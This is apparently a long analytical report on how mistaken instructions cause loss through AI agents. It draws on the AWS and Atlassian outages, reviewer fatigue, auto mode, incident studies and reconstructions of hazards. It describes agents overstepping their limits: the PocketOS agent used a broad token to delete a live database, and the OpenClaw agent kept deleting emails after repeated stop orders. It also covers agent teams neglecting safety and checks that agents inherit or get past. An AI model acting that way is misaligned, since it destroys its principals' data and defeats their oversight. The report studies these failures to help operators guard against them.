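On 28 February 2017, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, were investigating a slow billing process in S3, which stores data for many websites. At 9:37 a.m. Pacific time, an authorized engineer following an established procedure entered a command to remove a small number of servers. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), the engineer got one of the inputs wrong, and the tool removed a larger set of servers, as the command specified.

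The extra servers supported two other parts of S3, an index of where every stored object in the region was and a placement system that found room for new objects. Both lost so much capacity that they needed a complete restart, and S3 could not answer requests in the meantime. Other AWS services that relied on S3 in that region, including one that starts new virtual computers, also failed. King (2017) reported in *Here's Why Amazon's Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week* that the workplace tools Slack and Trello had problems too, and CBS News' *Amazon Web Services outage causes widespread internet problems* put the number of affected websites and apps in the thousands. The engineer had permission to work on one service, and the instruction's reach came almost entirely from shared infrastructure.

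AWS does not say when its staff noticed the failure, but it was almost certainly easy to notice, because the storage service had stopped responding. The long delay came from the restart. AWS had not fully restarted the index in its larger regions for many years, S3 had grown enormously in that time, and the necessary safety checks took longer than expected. The index began to serve requests again at 12:26 p.m. The placement system could not recover until the index worked, a fixed sequence of the kind Perrow describes. It finished recovering at 1:54 p.m., four hours and 17 minutes after the command.

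For the first two hours, AWS could not update the status of individual services on the page where customers check for outages, because the page's control panel depended on S3. Staff posted on Twitter instead.

The command presumably finished within moments, so stopping it sooner would have prevented almost none of the loss. The loss continued until the service returned, so T has to include the recovery time here. Shared infrastructure can therefore raise two terms of the formula. It increases the number of systems that fail, and it can prolong the repair by disabling tools that people need for it. Amazon has since limited how quickly and how far the tool can reduce capacity.

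### The wrong identifiers at Atlassian

Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking program Jira, made a mistake that reached fewer businesses than Amazon's but took far longer to undo (Atlassian, 2022). It wanted to delete an old add-on from its customers' sites because it had built the same functions into one of its main products. The team that requested the deletion was supposed to supply the add-on's identifiers but instead supplied those of the customers' entire sites. The deletion software accepted both kinds and removed whatever an identifier referred to, without prompting the user to confirm which kind they meant.

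Atlassian checked the script but did not find the wrong identifiers. Reviewers looked at how the script called the deletion software but did not check what the identifiers referred to. A trial in a test environment could not reveal the error because those identifiers did not exist there. Engineers then ran the script on 30 live sites, and it removed only the add-on, because the identifiers for those sites dated from before the misunderstanding and were correct. That run showed that the script worked but did not test the wrong identifiers.

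The next run, from 07:38 to 08:01 UTC on 5 April, deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the deletions went through a standard procedure. The first customer complained at 07:46. If the script kept a steady pace, it had deleted about 300 sites by then, and halting it would have saved the other 575 or so. But Atlassian did not start its major-incident process until 08:17 and did not connect the complaint with the script until 08:53. By then the script had reached the end of its list, so the length of the list had set the limit on the damage.

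Recovery took up to 14 days. Atlassian restored the first customers on 8 April and the last on 18 April. It had practised restoring single sites but had no way to restore hundreds at once. The first method involved about 70 steps, many of them sequential, and took roughly 48 hours per batch of sites. Staff calculated that they would need three weeks at that rate, so they switched to a method that reused each site's old identifiers. This removed more than half the steps and cut the time to about 12 hours.

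Atlassian stored many customers' data in the same databases but kept each customer's records separate, and more than 99% of its customers noticed no disruption. However, sharing databases slowed the repair. Staff could not return a whole database to its state before the deletion because other customers were still using it, so they had to extract the missing records piece by piece.

The script had also deleted customers' web addresses and their administrators' contact details. The normal support form required a valid web address, so most affected customers could not use it, and Atlassian did not have a complete list of whom to call. By the company's account, customers lost no more than five minutes' worth of data, so almost all the harm came from the time without service.

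Neither company's mistake involved an AI agent. In both cases software did what people told it to do, so the incidents are good evidence of how far a mistaken instruction can spread. They are weak evidence of whether a modern agent would have questioned the same command or list.

### PocketOS and the token

The PocketOS deletion of April 2026 shows the effect of scope, but not what happens when an AI agent faithfully carries out a wrong instruction, because the agent exceeded its task. The founder, Jer Crane, describes a routine job in the staging environment, the copy of a system where programmers try out changes, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, made by Cursor and running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a storage volume. Railway, which hosted the database, agrees that nobody had asked for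 a deletion, though it may have relied on Crane's account.

The agent found a token that PocketOS had created for adding and removing web domains, but the token carried authority over everything in the company's Railway account. The agent guessed that a deletion would affect only staging, and sent one request that deleted the live database in nine seconds. If the token had covered only domains, the same request would have returned an error.

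Crane and Railway disagree about why the token was so powerful. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to restrict tokens and gave no warning. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds of token that already existed, but concedes that the setup process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work needed. On either account, PocketOS did not understand what access it was granting. Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known this.

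Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so the request appeared to destroy them too, and the most recent copy Crane could find was three months old. The deletion happened on a Friday, and on Saturday morning drivers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the missing data.

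The deleted data could be recovered. Abdelwahab explains that the request had only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also kept off-site copies for disasters. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane announced the recovery that Sunday, and that both sides said the restoration took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive had stepped in. The repair itself therefore took up very little of the outage. Railway now delays such deletions by 48 hours.

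A backup reduces exposure only if the same action cannot reach it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes a $124 billion fund that had copies of its data in more than one region of Google's cloud. A deletion by Google also reached those copies, but a backup with another company saved the fund.

### Do better agents get wider access?

An agent's scope depends on how much access people give it. They may give more capable agents more access, since a firm is unlikely to connect a poor agent to its payment system, but the evidence for this is thin.

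*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) has the best data, covering 177,436 publicly available tools that connect agents to other software. Some tools only read information or help to analyse it. "Action" tools change something, for example by editing a file, sending an email or moving money. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use. General-purpose tools, which let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer, drove the increase.

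Models improved greatly over those 16 months, so the trend fits the assumption that people give more access to better agents. But it would look much the same if firms had become used to agents, had felt pressure from competitors, or had found the tools easier to obtain. Stein measured use by counting downloads, which do not show whether an agent ever called the tool or which model the agent ran on. To confirm the assumption, a researcher would need to compare the permissions that the same operators gave to weaker and stronger models, ideally at the same time, and Stein's data do not allow that comparison.

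Programmers built 6% of new tool packages with AI help in January 2025, and 62% in February 2026. This suggests that better coding models directly increase the number of systems an operator could open to an agent, because they make connections easier to build, though the operator still has to decide to open them.

Individual cases show no single pattern. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit began to separate development databases from live ones automatically after an agent deleted a live database in 2025, so access became narrower while models were getting better. At PocketOS, Crane stressed that he had paid for the most capable model available and given it explicit safety rules. That may have made him more willing to let it work alone, but it doesn't explain the token, which he had created to manage domains. He did not know its full powers.

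The PocketOS agent also shows how greater capability could widen scope without any new permissions. A weaker agent might have stopped at the credential error, but this one searched other files, found a token, and worked out how to use it. Stein notes that an agent with a general tool for running code can get into a service such as Google Drive if it has the right token, even without a tool made for that service. The scope of such an agent includes every system whose credentials it can find and use, even if nobody meant it to have them. One incident can't establish how often this happens, but an operator who installs a better model may increase the exposure without changing any permissions.

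## Autonomy: what is lost when people check less often

Nobody looked at the PocketOS agent's request before the agent deleted the database. A token with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion, and a person with the power to refuse the request probably would have too.

A checkpoint gives a person a chance to catch an error, and it limits how much the agent can do before then because the work stops until the check is done. Glancing at a running job also gives a person a chance to catch the error, but it doesn't set that limit. In the example of the wrongly changed payment terms, if a colleague looks in every half hour, a clerk could spoil 90 records before the first look, while the agent would already have spoiled every record it could open. If the work must stop for a check after every 90 records, the loss at the first check is $1,800 with either of them. An operator who replaces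 a clerk with a faster agent should therefore measure the interval between checks in actions rather than minutes.

### What a longer interval costs

In the mail-order shop with the mistaken list of 40,000 customers, a check after the first 50 credits kept the loss to £1,000 instead of £800,000. If the manager always notices the mistake at the first check, the loss is proportional to the number of credits between checks. It would be £10,000 with a check every 500 credits and £100,000 with one every 5,000. If the mistake enters partway through a job, such as when someone changes a setting, the average loss is about half as large because the next check is, on average, only half an interval away.

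Operators lengthen the interval between checks because frequent checks use up staff time. Suppose each check costs £1 of the manager's time, the usual list has 400 names, and one list in 100 is wrong. Checking every 10 credits then costs £40 a job in time and an average of £2 in losses, while checking every 200 credits costs £2 in time and an average of £40 in losses. The cheapest interval is about 45 credits, at roughly £18 a job. If wrong lists became four times rarer, the best interval would only double, to about 90, because it varies with the square root of how rare the mistakes are. An operator who responded by checking a quarter as often would be checking too rarely.

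### Approvals given without reading

Real reviewers miss things. If a reviewer has the same chance of catching the error at every check, and each check is a fresh look, then for a long job:

expected loss ≈ cost of one interval ÷ chance of catching the error at each check

A reviewer who catches the error half the time needs two checks on average to find it, so the loss doubles. If the reviewer approves everything, the loss grows until it reaches the full exposure, no matter how many checks there are.

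The best measurement of this chance comes from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, which used to ask users to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after answering 50 or more requests.

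In the shop example, a 13.6% chance of catching the mistake at each check raises the expected loss from £1,000 to about £7,350. A 5% chance raises it to £20,000, the same as with a perfect reviewer who checks only once every 1,000 credits. These figures are optimistic because they assume that a manager who missed the mistake at the first check might still catch it at a later one. Someone who believes the list is correct may go on believing it through all 800 checks. If a mistake missed at first is never caught, a 5% chance of catching it at the first check leaves an expected loss of about £760,000. A single irreversible act, such as deleting a database, allows only one check, so a reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors reduces the expected loss by 13.6%.

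Adding checks can increase the expected loss if it makes people less alert. If the shop checked every 150 credits instead of every 50, and the manager stayed more alert and caught 17% of errors rather than 5%, the expected loss would fall from £20,000 to about £17,600. People also stop reading warnings when many arrive at once. In 2022, for example, a Citigroup trader dismissed a pop-up containing 711 warnings.

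The experiment probably understates how carefully people protect their own work. The testers were in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces manual approval. Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, which is weaker evidence because most requests are harmless and deserve approval. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. Some of those rejections must reflect changes of mind or taste, yet they suggest that people read more closely when a request contains a real decision. The shop's manager could spot the error in a plan to "credit 40,000 accounts" before any money moved.

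The person reviewing a wrong instruction is often the one who gave it. A manager who typed £200 for £20 may spot the slip on review, but one who wrongly believes that the live ledger is a test copy will approve the request even after reading it carefully. Catching that kind of mistake requires a reviewer who doesn't share the belief. A tester's refusal of an obviously dangerous command is little evidence of how often reviewers would catch such mistakes.

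### How long agents now work alone

People usually quote the time horizon for this, a figure published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

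The hours in a 27-hour horizon measure how difficult a task is, not how long a model works, or could safely work, without supervision. The model may finish such a task in far less time, and it fails half the time on tasks of that difficulty. An operator deciding when to check would want a success rate closer to 99%, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a horizon at 99% success would require many more tasks.

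Horizons on everyday work look much shorter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Part of the gap arises because METR sets task lengths by timing generally skilled people, and a specialist can be up to ten times faster. Models also do worse on tasks that can't be scored automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one of METR's new tests had models design evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful.

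Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long people actually leave Claude Code alone by timing how long it worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. By comparison, METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models of that period, was nearly five hours. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models cannot be the only reason for it. Users may have come to trust the agent more, or given it more ambitious work.

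New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, rather than as neglect. That may well be right, but approval makes the agent wait until someone has checked the step, while an interruption comes after the agent has started. It works only if the user notices the problem in time, and it can't undo a deletion that took nine seconds.

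People were also less involved in harder tasks. When outside developers gave Claude tasks, people had some involvement in 87% of its actions on the simplest ones and 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, though complex tasks may also come disproportionately from experienced users.

These figures predate 14 August 2026, when new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans began to start in "auto mode", in which a second program reviews each action and blocks the ones that look harmful. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that the average time between interruptions is nine times as long as under the old default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, started an agent at 10 p.m. and it worked until 5 a.m. By June, before the change, 62% of users had at some point either switched off permission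 checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer.

The size of a loss depends on how much work is done between checks, and neither the time between checks nor the length of task a model can finish is enough to measure that alone. In 45 minutes, a model may do work that would take a person days. As models become able to finish longer tasks, one wrong instruction can lead to more work before anyone sees the result, even if the time between checks stays the same.

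### 695 incidents at low and high autonomy

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, the source of the egg purchase described earlier, compares failures under close and loose supervision. Four researchers at Carnegie Mellon University started with 3,754 records from two public collections of AI incidents, as they stood on 17 June 2026. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, for an "agentic" tag, and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". Removing duplicates left 950 candidates. They read the linked reports and dropped 255 cases in which the system was not an agent, no actual failure or harm occurred, or the trouble did not arise between the agent and the people dealing with it, which left 695 cases.

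The researchers checked a random sample of 280 records that the search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, which implies that the search missed about 230 in all. All 23 fit the existing categories.

The researchers coded 453 cases as low autonomy, meaning the user took part each time the agent contributed. They coded 242 as high autonomy, meaning the agent took the lead and the user only delegated the task, approved proposals or observed. They sorted the failures into 12 overlapping types, such as "insufficient control" and "no effective repair", and found every type at both levels of autonomy.

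Each type took a different form as autonomy increased. One type, an error that nobody notices in time, typically sat in a finished document at low autonomy. The consulting firm Deloitte delivered an A$440,000 report with invented references to an Australian government department, and an outside academic caught them after publication. At high autonomy, the error went straight into working systems. An agent made by Lovable, which builds websites, wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

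Mistakes also became harder to repair. A chatbot's false statement can at least be corrected, although Microsoft's Copilot repeated one about a German journalist three days after its removal. When a Google agent set out to clear one project's temporary files, it deleted a whole section of the user's disk with a command that bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the data largely failed.

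Of the 60 incidents in which people saw a problem but had no real opportunity to stop it, 54 were at high autonomy. This is the expected pattern if fewer checkpoints give people fewer chances to intervene, but *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* warns against reading the counts as frequencies. The counts cover incidents that journalists and volunteers recorded, which rarely include failures that firms caught internally. The records also span ten years, and most of the high-autonomy cases are recent, so the comparison is partly between older and newer systems. The two autonomy levels are also coarse. A user who approves a plan beforehand and one who reads a summary afterwards both count as high autonomy, although only the first could have prevented anything.

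The study's data don't support its claim that lowering autonomy changes which form of failure a deployment produces "rather than whether it produces one". The collection contains only failures, so if closer supervision had prevented nine mistakes out of ten, only the tenth would appear in it. All 12 types of failure were found at low autonomy, which shows that supervision doesn't eliminate any of them, but it could still make them much rarer.

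Its account of how checkpoints fail is more useful to an operator. An agent can skip the approval step, the step can be missing for the one operation that matters, approval can become a formality, or the agent can inherit the authority of the person the step was meant to restrain. Harm can also occur when a person carries out every change. At Meta in 2026, an agent posted inaccurate technical advice on an internal forum without the approval of the employee who had asked it the question. An engineer followed the advice, and for almost two hours staff could see company and user data they weren't authorized to view, according to Futurism. Meta said that the agent had changed nothing itself and that further checks by the engineer would have avoided the problem.

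### Kiro and the second signature

Amazon's cloud division had a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 after the coding agent Kiro chose to delete and recreate an environment. This is an example of inherited authority. Changes to live systems there normally required approval from two people. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that the division treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions, so the engineers did not need a second person's approval. A senior employee told the Financial Times that the engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without human intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", as quoted in GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*.

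Amazon disputes the emphasis. It says the event affected one service, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. It also says misconfigured permissions could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or a manual change. Amazon calls the report of a second such outage in its cloud division false, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the other event took place elsewhere in the company.

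Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the same environment. But misconfigured permissions can remove a checkpoint, so Amazon's explanation is consistent with the claim that a second person's approval was missing. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that it also saw the lack of review as part of the problem.

A second person's approval is useful because that person did not give the order and may not share the first person's mistake. An engineer who types a command at least reads it before asking a colleague to approve it. If an agent acts with the engineer's authority, the engineer may not have seen the command, so a process meant to involve two people can run without either of them.

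### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment work at Meta, asked an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source program, to look through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Yue also told it "don't action until I tell you to" (posts reproduced in Willison, 2026). The instruction was sound and included a checkpoint, and it had worked well on a small test inbox.

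The real inbox was much larger. A language model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session outgrows the limit, the program compresses the earlier part into a summary, which is called compaction. The summary left out Yue's instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting emails.

At 6:00 p.m., Yue asked what was going on, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on. Yue could not stop it by phone and had to run to the computer where it was working. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* reports that it had deleted more than 200 emails by then.

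The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that ignored a safety rule. If Yue's explanation is correct, the rule was no longer in the agent's working text. The agent had not been given a wrong instruction, but an operator who had given one would have depended on the same two safeguards, the checkpoint and the order to stop. The checkpoint existed only as a sentence in the working text, so it could disappear without anyone removing it. The order to stop went through the same chat as the order to work. Yue took about a minute to notice the problem and decide to stop the agent, and making it halt took longer. An operator who plans to interrupt an agent instead of approving its actions needs a way to end the process that does not rely on the agent reading a message.

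The successful trial on a small inbox gave false reassurance, because the fault appeared only with a large inbox, where it could also do more damage.

### Can other agents do the checking?

If people stop reading after fifty requests, an automated reviewer is an obvious replacement. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and that rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped six that it would have allowed. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of that gap.

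These results concern the agent's errors far more than the operator's. The comparison of real sessions excludes harm that the user explicitly asked for, which would usually include harm from a wrong instruction carried out faithfully. Auto mode checks for actions that are destructive or irreversible, and for actions that do not match what the user wanted. It might allow a request for 40,000 ordinary credits from a manager with authority to grant them. The 89% is good evidence that a program can spot dangerous commands better than a tired person can, but the rate for wrong instructions could be much lower.

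Agents that review one another's work have a less encouraging record. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was required to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. No program could do both on the data supplied, so the agents had to choose what to sacrifice.

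Teams sacrificed more patients than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, teams caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five points or less with two weaker models. The models ranked differently on a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. How a model behaves when working alone is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

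Requiring a reviewer's approval before any programmer could finish a part did not reliably help. The researchers tried separate reviewers, programmers who reviewed one another, and a manager who reviewed everything, and then told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the failure to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group tends to leave a problem to someone else, as seen in studies of human bystanders. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, found that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents. On the sepsis task, these differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. On the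 recommender task, they explained the gap consistently for only one model, so the evidence for this mechanism is stronger on the sepsis task than in general.

In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for everyone before dividing up the work, and made one programmer responsible for the safety of the complete system, with authority to change any file. This brought teams back to the level of a single agent on the sepsis task. On the recommender, teams came within a few points of that level for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained eight points short. The specification alone did not make agents test more or find more problems, but it seems to have made their separate decisions more cautious.

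The study tested only Claude models, and its safety scores measure one side of a forced trade-off, so anything that makes agents more cautious raises the scores. It also included no orders that were simply mistaken. But the gap in responsibility between the agents applies directly to the shop. A reviewer agent that checks whether each credit is for £20 and goes to a real customer will approve all 40,000. Only an agent assigned to check whether the whole list makes sense, and able to halt the work, could catch the error.

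Even that agent may miss the same errors as the first one. If both run on the same model, the second may approve the wrong list for the same reason the first did, much as 50 copies may all accept the same wrong price list.

Some operators have people check only the actions that matter most. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. An engineer at the software company Gusto, whom Vorwerck interviewed, uses auto mode for most work but checks every action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. This could reduce the number of requests enough for people to read them. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that outside developers had built on Claude, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, so a person who approved only those would see one action in 125. The shop would also need a rule based on quantity, because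 a single £20 credit is easy to reverse and would never reach the manager, however many the agent issued.

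## Whether more capable agents notice that an instruction is wrong

When people check only a small share of an agent's actions, the agent is often the last to read an instruction before carrying it out. Its chance of spotting a mistake depends on its ability and on where the evidence of the mistake is.

### Where the evidence is

An agent can sometimes tell that an instruction is wrong from the instruction alone. If the mail-order shop's manager asks for a credit of £20,000 for each late parcel, an agent needs only a rough idea of what mail-order goods cost to see that the amount is absurd.

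Other mistakes conflict with files the agent can read. A list of 40,000 late parcels would be plausible for a large retailer, but this shop's delivery records show 400. To notice the mistake, the agent has to compare the list with the records.

An agent will notice some hazards only if it checks for them. In an incident that Wang and colleagues recreated, Anthropic's Cowork agent reorganised a user's documents by copying them and deleting the originals. The files on the computer were empty placeholders for documents stored in Apple's iCloud, so the copies were empty too. The request was reasonable and nothing contradicted it, but the agent could have checked the file sizes first.

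Only the operator can recognise the remaining mistakes. For example, the manager might type £20 when they meant to offer £15. Both amounts are ordinary, and neither appears in any file. The agent could ask, but it has no more reason to ask about the amount than about the wording of the apology.

A more capable agent knows more about what is normal, connects more of what it reads, and is better at foreseeing what a command will do. This helps it notice absurd values, conflicts and hidden hazards, but it can't work out what the operator intended if there is no evidence of it. The operator can provide that evidence by, for example, keeping a written policy that sets a shop's credit at £15, so that the agent can notice when a mistyped amount conflicts with it.

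*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines 100 records of people working with coding agents and gives a rough estimate of how much an agent cannot infer. In 56% of the records, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, an agent could have inferred 52% from the project itself. The other 48% were presumably known only to the user, or had not yet occurred to anyone. These figures cover omissions rather than wrong details. Software projects also probably keep better records than most offices do, so an office agent may be able to infer less.

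### Rebuilding incidents with and without the hazard

The fullest evidence on hidden hazards comes from ROGUE-AI, a system Wang and colleagues built to reconstruct reported incidents. AI agents from several companies searched the web and collected 253 reports of incidents from January 2025 to October 2026. The researchers kept the 199 reports that they could verify and in which an action the agent chose had caused the harm. Other AI agents used these reports to build 108 replications of 96 incidents.

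Each replication gives a model the reported task and ordinary tools in an offline copy of the situation. A matched control removes only the hazard blamed in the report. In the Replit control, for example, the database is temporary. If a model causes harm only when the hazard is present, the hazard explains the difference. An ordinary program checks the files, payments and messages at the end for evidence of harm.

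The catalogue shows a mismatch between what researchers test and what goes wrong. Attackers were involved in 88 of the 89 incidents that researchers demonstrated on real products, but 62 of the 72 incidents with real-world harm had no attacker. In those 62, the agent typically did its task and missed an ordinary hazard.

Five models ran each replication three times: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Their harm rates were 18% to 33% with the hazard and at most 1% in the control sessions, which had no hazard. The difference was statistically clear in 32 replications and only suggestive in another 23.

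These rates include 60 replications with an attacker, such as a tool whose maker had hidden malicious code in it. In the 48 replications without an attacker, the share of sessions with harm ranged from 20% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 31% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the ten replications where the agent had acted on the wrong target, the five models had similar rates, from 17% to 21%.

The choice of model had little effect on harm. In 18 replications every model caused harm, in 51 none did, and in the other 39 the results differed between models. Differences between replications accounted for 75% of the variation in harm, and differences between models for 2%. Swapping one of these models for another should therefore help much less than removing the shared database. But all five models are fairly recent, so the 2% figure is a poor guide to how much a new generation might improve.

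### Older, newer, weaker and stronger models

To see whether generations differ, Wang and colleagues ran older or weaker models through the 51 replications in which none of the five models had caused harm. Those models repeated the reported mistake in 23 of them, without any change to the replication. One of the 23 reconstructs a case in which an agent got the unit wrong and transferred about $441,000 in crypto tokens. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, made the same transfer, but GPT-5.6 Luna didn't make it in any of 60 further sessions. General knowledge should be enough to spot an amount that is wildly wrong, and newer models do seem to catch it.

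Agents have also improved at avoiding hidden hazards, though more recently. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated the iCloud deletion in 28 of 30 sessions. Claude Sonnet 5.5, tested later, did not repeat it. It also avoided harm in four other replications where at least four of the five earlier models had caused it. Its overall harm rate of 12% covers only 63 replications, partly because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in 30 others. The margin of error is 9% to 18%, which includes the 15% rate of the best earlier model on the same set. The direction is encouraging, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. Rerunning the replications costs between 54 cents and $47 per model, so vendors could easily measure the improvement with each release.

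OpenAI's two models showed the opposite pattern. Sol caused harm in 25% of sessions and Luna in 18%, although OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship and Luna as the fast, affordable model. Most of that gap comes from replications with an attacker, where the rates were 26% and 16%. Without an attacker they were 24% and 20%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with roughly 150 sessions per model. Sol did slightly better on wrong targets.

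Luna may also have caused less harm because it got less done. In the simulations that recorded whether the model finished its task, Luna finished 94 of 234 and Sol 143 of 250. An agent that gives up before running the tests can't wipe the database by running them. But task completion doesn't fully explain the differences between models, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished more of its tasks than either and had a harm rate close to Luna's. Still, a model that avoids accidents by failing at its tasks is less useful to an operator than its harm rate suggests.

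OpenAI has since replaced Sol as its flagship. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports results from the company's own test of whether a model oversteps its intended scope when a task is hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is a large change within one year, but the test measures departures from a sound instruction. An agent that stays within its scope can still follow a wrong instruction to credit 40,000 customers.

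### What happened when the researchers named the hazard

A model may cause harm because it did not recognise the hazard, or because it recognised the hazard but did not treat it as a reason to stop. To distinguish these causes, Wang and colleagues chose 7 to 11 replications for each model in which it had caused harm in at least two of three sessions. Without changes, these replications led to harm in 85% to 98% of sessions.

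The researchers then added a note after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence, such as a warning that the tests would drop the live database. With this note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in only 1 of 40 sessions. The other models also improved, although the worst still caused harm in 62% of sessions. When a note of equal length left out the hazard, harm occurred in 83% to 98% of sessions, so the models were reacting to the content of the warning and not just to an interruption.

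When the note gave the fact but not the consequence, Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 58% of sessions. It usually stopped if it knew the consequence, but it often failed to infer it from the fact. A more capable model should be better at foreseeing consequences, so this is the most direct evidence that ability could help. Repeating an existing rule in the user's message was less effective, leaving harm at 67% to 80%.

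Another model read the transcripts of 164 harmful sessions by Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agent didn't name the hazard before acting in any of them. In 64 sessions, it had already read an output that showed the hazard, such as a list of files with a size of zero, and needed only to understand it. In the other 100, it had apparently never seen the evidence and would have needed to investigate further.

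The researchers also reran the harmful step, changing one detail at a time, and found at least one cause for 118 of 208 harmful sessions across all five models. In 94 of these, the task had asked for the harmful step or the agent had never seen the hazard. In another 42 sessions, mostly by Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, even a late warning did not change the outcome, so noticing the hazard would not have been enough.

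Warnings are a less useful remedy than these results suggest, because the researchers wrote each one knowing exactly what would go wrong. An operator who knew that could often remove the hazard instead. Companies that make tools could still warn about dangers they know of, as Wang and colleagues recommend.

Another weakness of the study is that its replications are simulations, and their builders had to fill gaps because incident reports rarely include the conversation that led to the harmful step. When a different AI model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the first versions, the two versions agreed for only six of them on whether the harm would recur. Seven of the 108 replications lack a control that differs only in the hazard. The results do seem to carry over to real products, at least for deletions and similar actions. Codex and Claude Code, the coding agents sold by OpenAI and Anthropic,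 each caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions across ten replications, about as often as the same models did in the researchers' own setup. All six failures were in the iCloud replication.

### Tests of false premises

Benchmarks with invented questions test more directly whether a model notices a problem, because it can't pass just by failing to finish a task. BullshitBench, for example, asks models nonsensical questions and scores whether they object. Before the third quarter of 2025, models from every company accepted the nonsense at least half the time, according to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*. Late that year, new Claude models began objecting more than 70% of the time, much more often than GPT and Gemini.

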